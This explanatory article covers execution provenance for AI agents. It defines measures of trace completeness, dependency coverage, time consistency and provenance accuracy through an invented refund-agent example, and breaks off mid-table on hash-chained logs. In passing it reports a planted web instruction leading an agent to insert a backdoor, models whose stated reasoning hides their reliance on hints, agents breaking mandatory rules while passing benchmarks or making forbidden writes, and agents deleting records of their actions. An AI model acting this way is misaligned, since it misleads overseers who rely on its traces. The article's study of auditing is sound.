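# Execution provenance for AI agents: measuring whether a trace is complete, shows what depended on what, and is consistent in time

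## What an agent's trace records and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next choice. An agent's trace is the record of one run. It normally holds the user's request, the model's outputs, the calls to outside programs and the results that came back. Developers read traces to find out why a run failed, and auditors read them to determine what an agent did.

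Both uses assume that the trace contains what happened and shows how one step led to another, but there is no settled way to measure either property. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists four measures that still lack agreed definitions: trace completeness (how much of what happened the trace contains), dependency coverage (how many of the real dependencies between steps it captures), temporal consistency (whether its order and dates contradict one another) and provenance accuracy (whether the relations it records are correct).

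### One run in ten events

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that manages prompts and state. Everything around the model is usually called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A tool is a program, such as a database query or a script, that the harness can run at the model's request. Memory is a store of text that outlasts the run, so an agent can read what it wrote in earlier runs.

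Take an invented case. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

| No. | Event | In the trace? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks for a refund | Yes |
| 2 | The agent reads a stored memory item that says which account to pay | Yes |
| 3 | The agent looks up the order | Yes |
| 4 | The lookup returns the order and its price | Yes |
| 5 | The agent calls a refund script with the amount and the account number | Yes |
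| 6 | The script writes the refund to the payments database | No |
| 7 | The script emails a confirmation to the customer | No |
| 8 | The script returns "OK" | Yes |
| 9 | The agent adds the refund to the customer's entry in memory | Yes |
| 10 | The agent replies that a refund of $40 has gone through | Yes |

The model runs before each of the agent's actions, and the table folds each model call into the action it produced.

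The trace lacks the refund (6) and the email (7), the two events the customer cares about, because the harness logs the script as a single call, with one entry for the start and one for the "OK". The script runs in a separate process that writes nothing to the agent's log. The refund and the email are state changes, meaning effects outside the model's context. The memory write (9) is also a state change, but it passes through the harness, which logs it.

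This kind of gap is common. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes three observers of one coding run. An agent-level observer can record the prompt and the tool's name, arguments and result, but it does not directly observe what the tool does once the framework hands over to it. If the tool launches another process, touches an undeclared file or contacts a server, those effects may not appear as events. An operating-system observer can record the processes, files and connections, but a process number does not identify the agent or tool call responsible. A cross-layer observer keeps both records and the evidence for each link between them. Wong and Chen also warn that a reported call does not prove an effect. For example, a shell command can appear in a trace without having run. Likewise, the script's "OK" (8) is only a report of the refund, which itself consists of the entry in the payments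 database.

Zheng and colleagues give a more serious example. An agent refactoring code reads a web page containing a planted instruction and inserts a backdoor. A monitor in the application records a successful "execute script" call, and a monitor in the operating system records a process writing to a file. Neither record alone shows that a harmless task has turned into an attack.

Switching from one logging method to another may not fill a gap in the trace. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes hooks that subscribe to events the harness already emits, transcripts the harness keeps for its own use, and proxies that model and tool calls pass through. Each method captures only the calls that reach it. If the refund script opens its own connection to the payments database, none of them records the refund unless somebody also instruments the script.

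A trace can also miss events at the harness's own boundary. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a runtime logs a tool call as dispatched and the ticket service creates a ticket, but the worker process dies before the runtime stores the result. The trace then records the dispatch but not the ticket's creation. The same work describes an agent that appears to send one payment instruction twice. Either the tool executed twice or one execution left two visible records. For the refund agent, the total paid would be $80 in the first case and $40 in the second.

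### From a log to a graph

Even a trace with all ten events would leave out how they are related. A log lists events in order, so a reader can learn from it what happened. A trace gathers the events and artifacts of one run, where an artifact is anything with content, such as a document, a message or a tool's output. A provenance graph takes those events and artifacts as its nodes and adds typed relations between them, which the reader needs to learn what depended on what. Wang and colleagues call this graph the execution provenance of the run.

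In the refund log, the order lookup (3) comes straight after the memory read (2), but neither depends on the other. The script call (5) uses the account number from the memory item (2). Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that, in agent traces generally, a call may reuse a result from many steps earlier, while neighbouring calls may be unrelated. Their prototype rebuilds the links by searching the arguments of later calls for identifiers, such as a filename or a storage key, that an earlier response contained. It keeps looser matches, such as a shared search term, only as candidates. Exact matches can also be ambiguous. If the order record also listed the customer's account number, the number in the script call would match two earlier artifacts, and matching could not determine which one the model had used.

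Much of the vocabulary for such graphs is older than language-model agents. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, describes where a piece of data came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the customer, the shop and the refund agent all count as agents.

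*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses the PROV standard to describe the work of AI agents. It treats the AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, tool executions and model invocations as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. Its use case is a workflow under development for a metal 3D printer, in which a language model picks the best control option for each layer. Each decision informs the next, so one bad answer can affect later layers. An engineer can use the provenance graph to trace that answer back to the prompt and data behind it.

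Turning a log into a graph means splitting some of its records. A flat log often puts a tool call, its arguments and its result into one entry. Wang and colleagues separate them by classing anything with content that can be compared with other content as an artifact, and anything with an actor and a time interval as an occurrence. The order lookup (3) and its result (4) are therefore separate nodes, joined by a "generate" relation. This split is useful because the two can go wrong separately. For example, a lookup may run without a fault but return an outdated price.

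### Nine relations

PROV already has relations for using, generating and deriving. W3C illustrates the difference between using and deriving with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it, so the painting does not derive from that paint. This routinely happens with agents, since a harness may give the model far more text than it needs for its next step. Wang and colleagues keep these three relations as they are, give four other PROV relations a stricter meaning, and add "support" and "contradict", which compare contents and have no PROV counterpart.

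The last column of the table below lists the possible origins of each relation. The runtime records an instrumented relation during the run. An inferred relation is a judgement that a person or a model makes afterwards. A declared relation is one that the agent asserts.

| Relation | Meaning | Illustration from the refund run | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The harness supplied an artifact to a step | The step that called the script (5) had the lookup result (4) in its input | Instrumented |
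| Generate | A step produced an artifact | The order lookup (3) produced the lookup result (4) | Instrumented |
| Derive | One content is a transformation of another | The reply (10) repeats the price in the lookup result (4) | Inferred, declared |
| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something earlier | Another account in the memory item (2) would have changed the script call (5) | Inferred |
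| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Without the request (1) the agent would not have looked up the order (3) | Instrumented, inferred |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same location | The memory write (9) replaces the version of the customer's entry from event 2 | Instrumented, inferred |
| Invalidate | Later information with enough authority makes an item unusable | A bank notice that the account had closed would rule out the memory item (2) from then on | Inferred, declared |
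| Support | One content gives good reason to accept another | The database entry (6) bears out the claim in the reply (10) | Inferred, declared |
| Contradict | Two contents cannot both hold | A lookup result (4) with a different refund account would conflict with the memory item (2) | Inferred, declared |

"Trigger" concerns whether a step happened and "depend-on" concerns how it went, but neither relation requires that one thing be a good reason for another. Suppose the memory entry also noted that this customer complains a lot, and the agent paid at once because of the note. The script call would depend on the note, even though the note gives no reason to think that a refund was due. Evidence can also support a step that doesn't depend on it. The database entry (6) supports the reply (10), although the agent never read the entry and relied only on the script's "OK". The agent's trace therefore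 lacks the best evidence for what the agent told the customer.

Wang and colleagues define no relation for "came after" and leave order to the timestamps, because two steps can be adjacent in a log without either depending on the other. They also leave out a relation between an action and the policy that permitted it, and regard that question as open, though an auditor of a refund agent would probably want such a relation.

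### Where a recorded relation comes from

Finer logging would not fill in the whole table because, as Wang and colleagues explain, some of the relations are not events that a runtime could record. The harness can log that the memory item (2) was in the model's input when the model called the script (5), which is a "use". It cannot log whether the call would have named another account if the item had been different, because that run never took place. To find out, somebody has to repeat the step with the item altered, or track the flow of information through the run. To establish "support", a person or a model has to read both contents and apply a threshold that the annotators fixed in advance. Other relations can be logged directly in some cases. A harness that automatically retries a call after an error can log the "trigger", and a memory store that keeps numbered versions can log the "update".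 A single provenance graph thus mixes facts that anyone can check against the log with judgements that others might dispute.

Declared relations are the weakest evidence of what depended on what. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and readers of a trace can easily mistake that text for a record of what caused the action. If the refund agent writes that it is paying the account on the order record, the trace records that statement but not what determined the account number, which may have come from memory.

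Experiments on stated reasoning justify the caution. Researchers usually plant a hint in a question, then check whether the model's answer follows the hint and whether its explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found that features such as the position of the right answer in the worked examples swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. The text a trace keeps also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 10,506 answers in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint, and compared each model's internal reasoning text with the answer a user would see. The two diverged in 55.4 percent of cases, ranging from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B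 to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

These rates come from exam-style questions and may be quite different when an agent chooses an argument for a tool. *Lie to Me* and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* both also report that reasoning models are more faithful than models without a reasoning stage. Stated reasoning is still worth recording because it suggests which dependencies to test, but it cannot replace testing them.

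### Why a correct answer is not enough

A run can have all of these gaps and still succeed. Anthropic distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks the final state for a processed refund and the transcript for calls to verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. The kettle refund would pass the check on the final state, but a search of its trace would find no confirmation call, because the script itself sent the email that the customer received.

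A correct outcome can also hide faults that the trace does record. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had perfect scores on a benchmark of final database states and final messages. In 48 of them, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. That figure probably overstates the problem, since the most common breach across the Claude runs, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Other breaches matter more. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches by violating mandatory constraints, and notes that the database can be correct even when the user has been misinformed. But a reviewer can find such breaches in a trace only if they happened where the harness was logging, so a breach inside the refund script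 would not appear.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) makes the distinction in its scoring, with separate marks for reaching the goal, following the process and having sufficient evidence. In one example, an agent repairs some code without touching any protected file, and the change passes every test, but the agent never ran the tests on the version it submitted. It gets 1 for the goal, 1 for the process and 0 for evidence. The benchmark multiplies the marks, so the joint score is 0.

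Two refund runs could end with the same payment, email and reply, even though one took the account number from memory and the other took it from the order record. The difference matters when the shop later discovers that the memory item was out of date and has to work out which past refunds relied on it.

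## Four proposed measures and how each would be calculated

In their survey, Wang and colleagues rate metrics for evidence attribution and safety as established, and metrics for debugging and recovery as partly established. Execution provenance is the only group they rate as merely proposed. Its four measures still lack agreed definitions, and the surveyed work has no established way to construct ground truth for them, meaning the correct answer that a record is compared with to produce a score.

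Wang and colleagues describe the measures in words, and only the violation count in the table below is their own suggestion. The other three formulas translate their wording into arithmetic. The last column adds a counterpart to each measure, because each is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, a trace that listed every conceivable event would be perfectly complete.

| Measure | Formula | Ground truth | Counterpart |
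|---|---|---|---|
| Trace completeness | Recorded events that occurred ÷ all events that occurred | An exhaustive record of the same run | False-event rate: recorded events that did not occur ÷ all recorded events |
| Dependency coverage | Real dependencies ("depend-on" and "trigger" relations) in the graph ÷ all real dependencies | Replays with one input altered | False-edge rate: recorded dependencies that are not real ÷ all recorded dependencies |
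| Temporal consistency | Number of violations (contradictions in recorded times or validity periods) | None | Number of checks that the recorded times allow |
| Provenance accuracy | Correct recorded relations ÷ all recorded relations | A judgement on each relation | Share of real relations that the graph lacks |

Let O be the set of events that occurred and T the set of events in the trace. Completeness is |O ∩ T| / |O|, and the false-event rate is |T − O| / |T|. Dependency coverage and the false-edge rate use the same two formulas, with O as the set of real dependencies and T as the set of recorded ones.

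Wang and colleagues explain that ground truth for completeness is the hardest to obtain by observation, because the missing part of a trace is by definition unrecorded. They suggest running the agent in a reference harness that logs everything. They consider dependency coverage more tractable, with one replay needed for each candidate dependency. The number of replays grows quickly, since even a ten-event run has 45 pairs of an earlier and a later event.

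### Completeness depends on the denominator

The refund trace contains eight of the ten events, so its completeness is 8/10, or 0.8. All eight happened, so its false-event rate is 0. Three of the ten events are state changes: the refund, the email and the memory write. Of these, the trace contains only the memory write, so its completeness over state changes is 1/3. A shop owner who saw only the 0.8 would not know that the refund was missing.

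Other reasonable choices give other scores for the same trace:

| What counts as an event | Recorded | Occurred | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only events that passed through the harness | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| All events, with each of the five model calls listed separately | 13 | 15 | 0.87 |
| All ten events | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| All events, with a call and its result as one event | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
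| All ten events, with a state change worth ten points and any other event worth one | 17 | 37 | 0.46 |
| Only state changes | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

Splitting logged events into smaller parts raises the score, and merging them lowers it, although the trace stays the same. The score also depends heavily on the weights. If each state change has weight w and every other event has weight 1, completeness is (7 + w) / (7 + 3w), which falls from 0.8 at w = 1 towards 1/3 as w grows. The weight of ten in the table is arbitrary.

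*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses a narrower unit, the action, defined as a tool call that changes the environment's state or sends data out. The test environment itself writes one ledger entry for each action, so the true number is known. When Theodoro gave an agent a tool that runs a whole script of operations in one call, the agent took 85.6 percent of its 1,283 actions through that tool, and its trace held one entry per script. The trace was complete when measured by calls, but it had separate entries for only about 14 percent of the actions unless somebody parsed the scripts.

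Counting log lines instead of events would also distort the score. Wong and Chen count occurrences and pieces of evidence separately for each relation in their graph. Seventeen separate openings of a file count as seventeen occurrences, but seventeen copies of one event's record count as one occurrence with seventeen pieces of evidence. If the harness logged the script call and its "OK" twice each, the refund trace would have ten lines for ten events but still lack records of the refund and the email.

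The perfect score for harness events is accurate, but it covers only one channel. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), if a deployment forces every call within a stated scope through a gateway, a missing record within that scope is meaningful. If only some tools go through the gateway, the paper requires an auditor to treat the other channels as unknown. A completeness score should therefore come with a list of the channels it covers.

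It also helps to fix the denominator before the run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) set denominators by task in advance, regardless of how an episode ended, and counted a safeguard as having run only if its record pointed to a session, tool call, artifact or checkpoint. The fixed denominator stops an evaluator from dropping inconvenient events after seeing the result, and the evidence rule reduces the number of false events.

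Even a well-chosen denominator suits only some readers of a trace. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a trace complete enough for debugging can be inadequate for accountability. For example, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

### Dependency coverage needs a false-edge rate

The script call (5) has four direct dependencies. It took the amount from the lookup result (4) and the account number from the memory item (2). It also depended on the customer's request (1). Suppose the customer asked for all the money back without naming a price. If they had asked for half, the amount would have been half as large. Finally, the lookup result (4) triggered the call by showing a valid order, without which the agent would not have called the script. Two relations therefore connect the lookup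 result to the call, a "depend-on" for the amount and a "trigger" for the call itself.

Value matching would find the sources of the price and the account number. These are two of the four dependencies, so its coverage is 0.5. Both links are real, so its false-edge rate is 0. It cannot detect the other two. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) notes that value matching misses dependencies that pass through a transformed value, such as a count, and purely control-flow dependencies, where one call happens because another returned. Here, the request shaped the amount without supplying a number to match, and the trigger is control flow.

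Here too, coverage depends on which dependencies the scorer includes in the denominator. A scorer who ignored the type of relation and counted connected pairs would find three dependencies. Matching recovers two of them, so coverage would be 2/3, or 0.67. Also including the triggers of the refund (6) and the email (7) would lower coverage to 2/6, or 0.33. A graph built from this trace cannot contain those triggers, because the trace lacks both events.

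Wang and colleagues describe completeness as covering relations as well as events. Adding just the script call's four dependencies to the ten events gives 14 items. The bare log contains 8 of them (0.57), and the log with the two matched links contains 10 (0.71). Scoring events and relations separately is clearer, because in a combined score extra links can make up for a payment missing from the log.

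Guessing dependencies can easily produce high coverage. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels each dependency as observed in the trace, declared through added logging, or inferred under an assumption. The weakest assumption is that each step used everything before it. Even observed links show only that two steps touched the same resource. In customer-service runs from the tau-bench benchmark, Zhao linked each consequential database write to every earlier read. Zhao treats the result as an upper bound because the trace does not show which read the write used.

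Under the weakest assumption, the script call would have a "depend-on" link and a "trigger" link for each of the four earlier events, or eight links in total. All four real dependencies are among them, so coverage is 1.0. The other four links are false. For example, the lookup call (3) affected the script call only through its result. The false-edge rate is 4/8, or 0.5.

The F1 score is a common way to combine the two kinds of error. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recorded links that are real) and recall (the share of real links that are recorded, which is coverage). Value matching has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5, while linking everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.0. Both have an F1 of 0.67, even though value matching misses half the real links and linking everything records one false link for every real one.

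Whether a false link or a missing link is worse depends on how the trace is used. Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit unknown, because it can blame one agent for what another did. But a shop looking for refunds that relied on an outdated memory item might prefer too many links to too few, because checking a false link would take a clerk only a few minutes, and a missing link could leave a customer unpaid.

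There is also some disagreement about when a matched value is a false link. The test in *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) rejects a match if the value was already available from the user or the system, or if the match is a coincidence, as often happens with common dates and short numbers. Suppose the customer had mentioned that the kettle cost $40. The test would then reject the link from the lookup result to the script call, even if the agent had ignored the customer's figure and used the price on the order. Only the account number match would remain, and measured coverage would fall to 1/4.

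*ContextRender* (2026) instead attributes the value to the earliest preceding tool result that contains it. If the order record also listed the account number, this rule would select the memory item, as long as the memory read counts as a tool call. That would be correct, but only because the agent happened to read its memory before looking up the order.

A graph can also be useful for prediction without having the right links. Zhao tested whether features of recovered dependency graphs help predict failure in six collections of agent runs. Zhao then built counterfeit graphs, in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps but the choice of steps was changed. After correction for multiple tests, the recovered graphs did not predict failure significantly better than the counterfeits in any collection. On tau-bench, the prediction score was 0.665 with the recovered graphs and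 0.654 with the counterfeits, where 0.5 is chance. The test had limited power because two of the four features were always the same in both kinds of graph. Still, it shows why good failure prediction is weak evidence that the links are correct.

### Time violations and incorrect relations

Calculating temporal consistency requires only the trace. Suppose the bank reported at 10:00 that the customer's account had closed, and the memory store marked the item invalid from that time, but the agent read it at 10:05. If the lookup result (4) also has an earlier timestamp than the lookup call (3), the trace has two violations.

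The late read is probably an accurate record of a mistake by the agent. The early timestamp is an error in the record itself, since a result cannot come before its call, and the most likely cause is that two clocks disagreed. A violation count adds the two kinds of fault together, so an accurate trace of an agent that made several mistakes can score worse than a trace with recording errors. One slow clock could also produce a violation at every lookup in a long run.

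A count of zero violations is informative only if there was something to check. The refund trace allows at least three checks: whether each of the two results came after its call, and whether the memory item was valid when the agent read it. It fails two of them. If the same trace recorded no times, it would have zero violations because no checks would be possible.

Of the four measures, provenance accuracy is the one whose definition Wang and colleagues consider open, because one run can have several defensible graphs. Annotators may disagree about how finely to divide the steps, whether an unnecessary passage in the model's input counts as a dependency, or whether the agent took a step because of something it had just observed or because its earlier plan already called for it. A score against a single reference graph therefore partly measures how well annotators agree. One alternative is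 to score against several acceptable graphs.

Suppose the refund graph contains five relations. The runtime recorded two: the lookup generated its result, and the step that called the script used that result. Value matching inferred two more, a dependency on the lookup result and one on the memory item. The agent declared the fifth, that the account number derived from the order record, but the number came from memory. The other four relations are correct, so accuracy is 0.8.

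Wang and colleagues advise against using a single score for such a mixture of logged facts and judgements. Separate scores would be 2/2 for instrumented relations, 2/2 for inferred ones and 0/1 for declared ones. An auditor who relied on the agent's own account would need to know that declared relations scored 0/1.

### The scores move independently

The table below starts from this trace and graph and makes one change at a time. Completeness is over all ten events.

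| Record of the refund run | Completeness | Dependency coverage | Time violations | Provenance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace and graph | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Add the refund and the email from other logs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Link the script call to everything before it | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Keep only the relations that the runtime recorded | 0.80 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.00 |
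| Delete all times | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

Each change makes one score perfect, but only the added logs give the shop new information about the run. Deleting the times destroys information, and so does discarding the inferred links, both of which were correct. An average of the four scores would mean little, and a developer free to choose which score to report could make any of these records look good.

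Im found a similar divergence among methods of judging agents' conduct. Im ran 2,160 customer-service episodes and scored each in several ways. A language model that judged the transcripts gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a transcript again, but it agreed with a check of the final database state on only 56.2 percent of episodes. Human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden database write in 11 episodes. The language model passed at least 10 of them, whereas a simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a write with whether one occurred.

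### What existing benchmarks label

Every measure except temporal consistency requires labelled runs, which are scarce. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that evaluates the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory, claims and state changes to recovery from errors. They give a benchmark the top rating for a capability only if it releases labels for individual instances and a metric calculated from them. A benchmark gets the middle rating if the capability appears in its released data but only some instances, or none, are labelled.

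Wang and colleagues then sorted benchmarks into six families and gave each family the rating of its best member, which makes the family ratings optimistic. The top rating for provenance relations requires labels for at least three of the nine relations, and no family reached it. Citation benchmarks label "support". Benchmarks that track untrusted data label its influence, which is evidence for "depend-on", and trace-debugging benchmarks label the step responsible for a failure, which is evidence for "trigger". The tool-use family labels none of the nine. No family has a benchmark that scores whether an agent repaired a failed run. They conclude that more tasks of the same kind would not close these gaps, and that the field needs labelled relations and runs that others can replay.

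Wang and colleagues acknowledge limits in their catalogue. They built their corpus by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may omit benchmarks that those citations didn't lead to. They rated the benchmarks jointly, without an independent second coder, so they have no measure of agreement between coders. The ratings also reflect what was available at the time, and the release of a single file of labels could change a benchmark's rating.

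Several benchmarks from the second half of 2026 label further parts of the chain. Wu and colleagues annotated ten agent traces by hand and found 234 dependencies, but have not yet published a full evaluation. They still list the lack of ground-truth benchmarks as an open problem. *RECON* (2026) tests agents' memory with questions whose answers come from a graph of dependence, revision and invalidation, but the graph describes events in a synthetic case, not the steps of the agent that answers.

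*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) defines a pass rate for agents that query databases. A trace passes if its query runs, fits the database's structure and has no critical mismatch with a reference query. The paper also reports how many correct answers come from invalid traces. Both figures measure whether the recorded computation was sound, so a trace could pass and still omit other things the agent did.

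In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) obtain ground truth without annotators by inserting a known fault, such as an out-of-date exchange rate, into a database pipeline. They therefore know the path from the fault to the visible symptom. Evidence recall is the share of objects on that path that the agent inspected, and evidence precision is the share of inspected objects that lie on it. If an agent names the right cause after covering less than half the path, its answer counts as a lucky guess. Seven models found the right cause 48 percent of the time on average, and an average of 18 percent of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Kwok and colleagues caution that recall measures coverage of one accepted path, not causal dependence. An agent can open a table without relying on it, or reach the right answer by another valid path.

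The closest existing score to dependency coverage comes from *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which turns the logs of web-search agents into graphs. It adds a link when the results of one search visibly contributed to a later search or to the answer. It also adds one when an agent searched again because an earlier search had failed, which resembles a "trigger". Against 100 graphs that people had annotated, the average F1 ranged from 0.814 to 0.860 across four language models. This score measures agreement with human readers about visible use of evidence. Sang and colleagues did not alter a search result to see whether the next query would change, so the score does not establish what share of the real dependencies the graphs contain.

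## What trace formats, logging laws and proofs promise

A benchmark can only be scored on finished runs, but some limits on a trace are set before the agent starts. For example, if a trace format has no field for memory writes, no run will record one as such. A law can require a company to keep a log, and a proof can show under what conditions the log will be complete.

### What each format has room for

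OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software produces about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the attributes for model calls, searches and tool calls, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends them to agents. Both have the status "Development", so the fields may still change. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

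The other formats in the table below come from research. PROV-AGENT builds on the PROV standard. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that wraps an agent's methods so that each call writes one record when it starts and another when it ends. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes Message-Action Traces, in which each step records who acted, what they did, what came back, how the step relates to earlier artifacts and which rules it passed.

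| | OpenTelemetry | PROV-AGENT | AgentTrace | Message-Action Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User request | Opt-in | Yes, in the prompt | Yes, in the prompt | Yes |
| Tool arguments and results | Opt-in | Yes | Summaries | Yes, with some values redacted |
| Memory reads and writes | Yes, by August 2026 | As general PROV entities | Only as cache, database or file operations | Yes |
| State changes | Only through OpenTelemetry's general database and web spans | As general PROV entities | Yes, if somebody turns on automatic capture | Yes, in filtered form |
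| Dependencies | Nesting of spans | PROV relations | Nesting of spans | Typed links |
| Validity periods | No | Through PROV's invalidation relation | No | No |

A missing field in a trace format limits how complete a trace can be, however good the logging is. A trace of the refund run could hold at most eight of the ten events if the format had no place for memory operations, and at most six if it also had no place for the refund and the email. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's list of operations covered chat, retrieval and tool execution but not memory. By August, according to Boyu Wang, it also covered memory. Before that, a developer could have logged a memory read as a tool call, but a reader would have had to work out what kind of call it was.

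A format that doesn't record validity periods limits checks of temporal consistency in the same way. Only two of the refund trace's three time checks could still be run, and the trace would look more consistent because the check on the memory item would be missing.

A trace format can define a field that nothing fills. AgentTrace can record database queries and web requests because it patches the common Python libraries that make them. It would record the refund if the agent's own process wrote to the payments database, but a script in a separate process needs its own instrumentation.

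The formats differ most in how they record dependencies. Nested spans show that one operation took place inside another. In the refund run, the memory read and the script call would appear under the same parent, with nothing to show that the account number passed from one to the other. AlSayyad and colleagues nevertheless expect nested spans to enable causal analysis. Message-Action Traces can record this kind of dependency with links such as "supports" and "derived_from", but a method is still needed for deciding when to add them. For "supports" links, Paduraru and colleagues suggest exact matching, a test of whether the evidence entails the claim, or a language model as judge. They have not yet reported an empirical study, so the accuracy of such links is unknown.

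A link can also have the wrong meaning. Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* links every action to its immediate predecessor, because timestamps alone cannot distinguish concurrent actions from sequential ones. This is a sensible way to record order, but the paper uses PROV's "was informed by" relation for these links and describes the result as a causal chain. In the refund run, the order lookup would then appear to depend on the memory read that came just before it, although it did not.

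In Message-Action Traces, each run comes with contracts, which are rules that a program can check against the trace. These can expose a missing record without outside evidence. For example, a verification step must come within a set number of steps before any call with side effects. If the refund trace contained the script call but no verification, the check would fail. The reader would not know whether the agent had skipped the verification or the harness had failed to log it. And a contract can find only the absence of something its author expected.

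### Fields that are off by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions cover nearly everything that passes through the refund agent's harness, but all content is opt-in, including instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results. For a tool call, the conventions always require only the operation's name, though they recommend including the tool's name and the call's identifier.

A default trace of the refund run could therefore show that the agent called a refund tool at 10:06 and that the call ended without an error, but not the $40 amount or which account received it. Completeness could still be 0.8, but dependency coverage would fall from 0.5 to 0 because the trace would contain no values to match.

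Opting in does not always record the content either. For retrieved documents, the conventions call for at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the text is optional. If somebody edits the document later, a reader with only the identifier cannot tell what the agent saw. Instrumentation may also let users filter or truncate messages, so two traces that follow the conventions can differ greatly in what they preserve.

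AlSayyad and colleagues keep more by default, including raw prompts and completions, but their package stores only summaries of a method's arguments and result. More importantly for completeness, they chose never to let a logging failure block the agent. If the remote log service is down, the package falls back to a local file, and if it cannot write a record at all, the agent carries on. Most developers would want this, since otherwise a log server crash could stop a shop's agent from paying refunds. But it means the format cannot guarantee a record of every event.

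### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

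High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. A shop's refund agent would probably not qualify. If it did, and an outside payments company ran the refund script, perhaps neither the agent's provider nor the shop would control the script's log.

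None of these three duties applies yet, as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope.

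The articles set no general threshold for completeness. Article 12 comes closest to setting one for remote biometric identification, where it requires the log to contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could calculate the share of uses for which the log has all four. For other high-risk systems, the article gives the purposes of logging but doesn't specify which events serve them, so two providers could reasonably measure completeness against different sets of events.

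Technical standards could fill this gap. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the need to have standards in place. A standard that set a completeness threshold would also have to define completeness, because no agreed definition exists.

### Why a hash chain cannot reveal a missing event

A log kept for six months is of little use if somebody can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues treat protection against modification as a separate attribute, called trace assurance, and found that the systems they surveyed seldom report it. Agents themselves are part of the threat, since they have sometimes removed records of their own actions.

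The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some content, and any change to that content almost certainly gives a different fingerprint. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes each of an agent's actions as one line in a file, along with the hash of the previous line. Suppose a log of the refund run has three lines, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones.

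| Line | Record | Fingerprint of the previous line | Fingerprint of this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent called the refund script for $40 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The script returned "OK" | 7c1e | b83a |
| 3 | The agent told the customer that the refund had gone through | b83a | 2f90 |

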